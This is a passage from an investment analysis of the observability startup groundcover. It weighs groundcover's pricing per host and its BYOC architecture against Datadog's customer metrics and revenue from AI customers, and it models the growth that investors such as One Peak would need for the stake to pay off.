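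Buyers of whole companies usually pay extra for control, and Palo Alto Networks could expect to sell Chronosphere's product to its own customers. One Peak typically buys minority stakes, so it should normally pay less. Still, the Chronosphere deal shows that a large company was recently willing to pay a high multiple for an observability vendor. That gives groundcover's investors a plausible way to sell their shares even if groundcover never replaces Datadog.

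Established vendors are buying companies as well. Lange reports that Dynatrace has lowered its forecast of earnings per share because of dilution from a deal for Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools. The deal could make groundcover a more attractive target for Dynatrace's competitors, but it also gives Dynatrace a stronger product for monitoring agents.

### Are customers leaving Datadog?

Azulay wants to replace Datadog and says its customers find its costs "increasingly difficult to justify". Datadog's results show no sign that customers are leaving in large numbers. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue rose 35% to $1.197 billion, according to a copy of the company's results in Earnings Whispers' *Datadog Beat Expectations, Guides In-line* (2026). The number of customers with an ARR of at least $100,000 rose 20%, to about 4,860.

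The total number of customers is growing much more slowly. It rose from 31,400 to about 33,400 in the year to June, according to Datadog's *FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). The total was 33,200 in Datadog's *FQ1 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), so the company gained only about 200 customers in the second quarter, compared with an average of 500 a quarter over the year. Small customers may be leaving faster, or fewer may be signing up, but the effect on revenue is small because customers who spend less than $100,000 a year account for only about 9% of Datadog's ARR.

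Gross revenue retention is a more direct measure. It shows how much of last year's revenue a company has kept, ignoring any extra spending by the customers who stayed. Datadog put it in the mid-to-high 90s, as a percentage. A year earlier its revenue was running at about $3.3 billion annually, so a loss of 3% to 5% would be

$100 million to $165 million a year.

If groundcover's ARR rose from $10 million to $30 million over the past year, the increase was 12% to 20% of that loss, so groundcover could have taken all its new business from Datadog without visibly changing Datadog's retention. Datadog's results are therefore compatible with the claim that groundcover has helped "hundreds of teams" leave, but not with a wider shift away from Datadog.

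Datadog is also earning much more from AI companies. More than 750 of them were customers in June, including 31 that spent over $1 million a year and eight that spent over $10 million. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz quotes Datadog as saying that companies built around AI provided 12% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Applied to that quarter's revenue of $886 million, this gives about $106 million from AI customers and $780 million from everyone else. Datadog says revenue from the second group has since grown by a percentage in the high 20s. If the increase was 28%, the latest quarter breaks down as

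780 × 1.28 = $998 million from other customers and

1,197 − 998 = $199 million from AI customers, or about 17%.

By this estimate, AI customers nearly doubled their spending in a year. Datadog now counts the AI laboratories of the largest cloud companies as AI customers, so some of the increase may come from this broader definition.

These customers also have a lot of bargaining power. Datadog's largest customer renewed a contract worth at least $100 million in the second quarter but planned to use the product less. It then spent well above its minimum commitment in the third quarter, yet Datadog's forecast for the fourth includes only the minimum. Several other large AI customers renewed early at lower prices. None of them left, but they demanded a better deal, as Azulay predicts customers will when the bill grows too large.

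### "The only company that has built it"

groundcover wrote in its funding announcement that AI requires a different observability architecture and that it "is the only company that has built it". The architecture it describes keeps complete telemetry in the customer's own cloud.

Seven weeks earlier, Datadog (2026) had announced a BYOC service that runs its platform in the customer's environment and keeps the data in the customer's object storage. TechTarget's *Datadog observability breaks away from SaaS with BYOC* reported that the service covered metrics, logs and traces. On its August call, however, Datadog described only logs as available, with metrics and traces to follow. An online media company had already replaced its old logging tool with the service, at petabyte scale, as part of a multiyear contract worth more than $30 million.

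Grafana Labs and ClickHouse sell BYOC services too. TechTarget calls BYOC increasingly popular among observability vendors, "especially newer startups". groundcover launched its version in 2024, about two years before Datadog did, so it can fairly claim to have been early.

Azulay made a narrower claim in The Next Web's *groundcover raises $100M to build observability for the AI era*, that groundcover is the only platform to combine eBPF with BYOC. This isn't quite right either, because customers can send data from Grafana's eBPF tool, Beyla, to Grafana's BYOC service. Datadog uses eBPF to monitor services and networks, and will have a similar combination once its BYOC service covers metrics and traces.

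groundcover does have a more unified product. It designed its sensor, storage and price to work together, whereas Datadog is adding BYOC to a business that has always stored its customers' data. That may make groundcover simpler to install and cheaper to run, but it's an advantage of a year or two, and a competitor with enough engineers can catch up. Datadog spent $492 million on research and development last quarter, including shares given to staff. That is nearly as much as groundcover's entire reported valuation.

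### Selling a product when the collector is free

In 2025, Grafana Labs donated Beyla's code to OpenTelemetry, where it became OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation. Anyone can use this collector for free, and its data works with any vendor that accepts the OpenTelemetry format. The collector was the most successful of the three eBPF tools in Krasnovsky's tests. Companies therefore no longer need groundcover to collect telemetry without changing their code.

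Companies that use a free collector still need somewhere to store the data, software to search it and people to keep both running. groundcover sells all of that as one product, along with features a free collector may lack, such as cost records for AI calls and an assistant that can query everything in one place. The licence fee mostly pays for work that the customer's engineers would otherwise have to do.

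This puts a rough limit on what it can charge. groundcover's estimate of $290,000 for a senior engineer's first year equals the licence fee for

290,000 ÷ 420 = 690 hosts.

A company with 100 hosts would pay groundcover $42,000 a year, far less than the cost of hiring someone to build and maintain its own system. A company with 2,400 hosts would pay $1 million a year, enough for more than three engineers. Either company's cloud bill would be similar whether it bought groundcover or built its own system. A large customer would need good engineers to build one and might prefer to have them work on its own products, but it could credibly threaten to build. So groundcover will probably have to give its biggest customers substantial discounts, which makes the seven-figure contracts harder to renew at the same price.

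BYOC also makes it easier for customers to leave groundcover, because they already hold their telemetry in databases that have open-source versions. They would lose groundcover's sensor and interface but keep their data.

### The case for investing

groundcover doesn't have to replace Datadog to be a good investment. Its sales target of $100 million is about 2% of Datadog's current yearly revenue. In the second quarter alone, Datadog's quarterly revenue rose by $115 million, equivalent to $460 million a year, or 15 times groundcover's assumed ARR. A market that is growing this much has room for a company of groundcover's size, even if Datadog keeps most of its customers.

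Rising data volumes should help groundcover find buyers. On the August call, Goldman Sachs analyst Gabriela Borges said engineers loved Datadog's new products while finance chiefs liked to complain about the bills. Datadog's chief executive, Olivier Pomel, said unpredictable bills caused by cardinality had been one of customers' longest-standing frustrations. An engineer from MagicSchool AI made a similar complaint to TechTarget about new AI features priced by the token. A fixed price per host is easy to explain to a company with such complaints.

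BYOC also lowers groundcover's costs, because customers pay for the machines and storage. Datadog kept 79.6% of its revenue in the second quarter after paying the direct costs of its service, which include cloud hosting and customer support. groundcover still has to pay support staff and run the control plane, but it might keep 90%. Each dollar of its revenue would then be worth

90 ÷ 80 = 1.125 times as much as a dollar of Datadog's.

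That advantage would raise a fair multiple only modestly, from 13 to about 15, so investors who pay 17 or more are still relying mainly on growth.

Datadog would also find it expensive to match groundcover's prices for everyone. Matching groundcover took a discount of at least 41% in the earlier 30 TB example. If Datadog had cut all its prices by 41% last quarter, it would have lost

0.41 × $1,197 million = $491 million of revenue.

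Datadog's operating profit, excluding items such as shares given to staff, was $334 million. The cut would have turned that into a loss of $157 million. Investors expect Datadog to protect its profits, so groundcover can probably keep undercutting Datadog's list prices for several years.

### The case against

Datadog can limit discounts to customers who threaten to leave. If those customers provided 5% of its revenue and each got 41% off, the discounts would cost Datadog about $25 million a quarter, or 7% of the same operating profit. The early renewals with AI companies show that it already negotiates this way. A customer can use groundcover's quote to get a better price from Datadog without ever buying from groundcover.

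Datadog is also addressing the complaints that groundcover relies on. Besides BYOC, it has introduced Infinite Cardinality Metrics, which lets customers add labels to custom metrics without paying more. Pomel said customers liked it, but that it was still early and Datadog might have to adjust the pricing. Customers who mainly object to surprise charges for metrics now have less reason to switch.

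Switching from Datadog is difficult, especially for a customer that uses many of its products. In June, 58% of Datadog's customers used at least four products and 13% used at least ten, up from 52% and 7% a year earlier. A large health insurer is expanding to 19. groundcover can replace the core products for logs, metrics and traces, but a customer that also buys security monitoring from Datadog might have to keep paying Datadog or find a third vendor. Torsten Volk, an analyst at Omdia, told TechTarget that much of Datadog's best functionality works only with Datadog's own collector. Companies that have built their operations around those features would have to replace them too.

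Pricing by the host creates a different problem, because groundcover earns nothing extra when a customer's data grows. If a customer adds 10% more hosts each year for three years while its data grows by 50% a year, its data more than triples, but groundcover's revenue from that customer rises by only about 33% at a constant price per host.

| | At the start | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 100 | 133 |
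| groundcover licence per year | $42,000 | $56,000 |
| Data, compared with the start | 1 | 3.4 |

A vendor that charges by volume would have to cut its unit prices by about 60% for its data charges to grow as slowly as groundcover's licence. In practice it would cut them somewhat, as Datadog has done for its AI customers, and keep part of the increase. Datadog's existing customers spend about 20% more each year, after allowing for those who leave. To match that without raising prices or selling extra features, groundcover would need its customers to run about 20% more hosts every year. But larger machines and Wand's software both reduce the number of hosts.

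This limits how much investors would gain from the growth Azulay describes, with telemetry doubling every few months. If his claim is true, more companies will look for an alternative to volume pricing, and groundcover will win new customers. But after they sign, most of the benefit of further growth in their telemetry goes to the cloud provider that stores it.

AI may also favour vendors with more money and data. Datadog has introduced Scout 1.0, its own model for investigating faults in production systems, and says it matches the best general models at a fraction of the running cost. Datadog also says its large volume of data has helped its AI research. groundcover has no comparable dataset because it doesn't store telemetry centrally. It can still use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which may improve fast enough to make a specialised model unnecessary.

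### How fast does it have to grow?

Suppose One Peak wants its investment to triple in five years, a reasonable goal for a firm that backs growing companies. If groundcover issued no more shares, it would have to be worth $1.5 billion in 2031. The revenue it would need depends on the multiple investors would pay then.

| Multiple in 2031 | ARR needed | Yearly growth from $30 million |
|---|---|---|
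| 13, like Datadog now | $115 million | 31% |
| 10 | $150 million | 38% |
| 5.5, like Dynatrace and Elastic now | $273 million | 55% |

The first two look achievable for a company that has just tripled its ARR. Even the third isn't out of reach. If growth slowed to 100% next year and then to 70%, 50%, 35% and 25%, ARR would reach

30 × 2 × 1.7 × 1.5 × 1.35 × 1.25 = $258 million.

But groundcover would be growing at 25% by the last of those years, closer to Dynatrace's current rate than to Datadog's, so the lower multiple might well be right. The company will probably also issue more shares, which would raise the valuation it needs.

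groundcover's published target is less ambitious than any row in the table. If the company took all five years to reach $100 million in ARR and investors then valued it at 5.5 times ARR, it would be worth $550 million, only 10% more than today's reported valuation. Reaching that target in three years would require growth of about 49% a year and leave two more years to expand.
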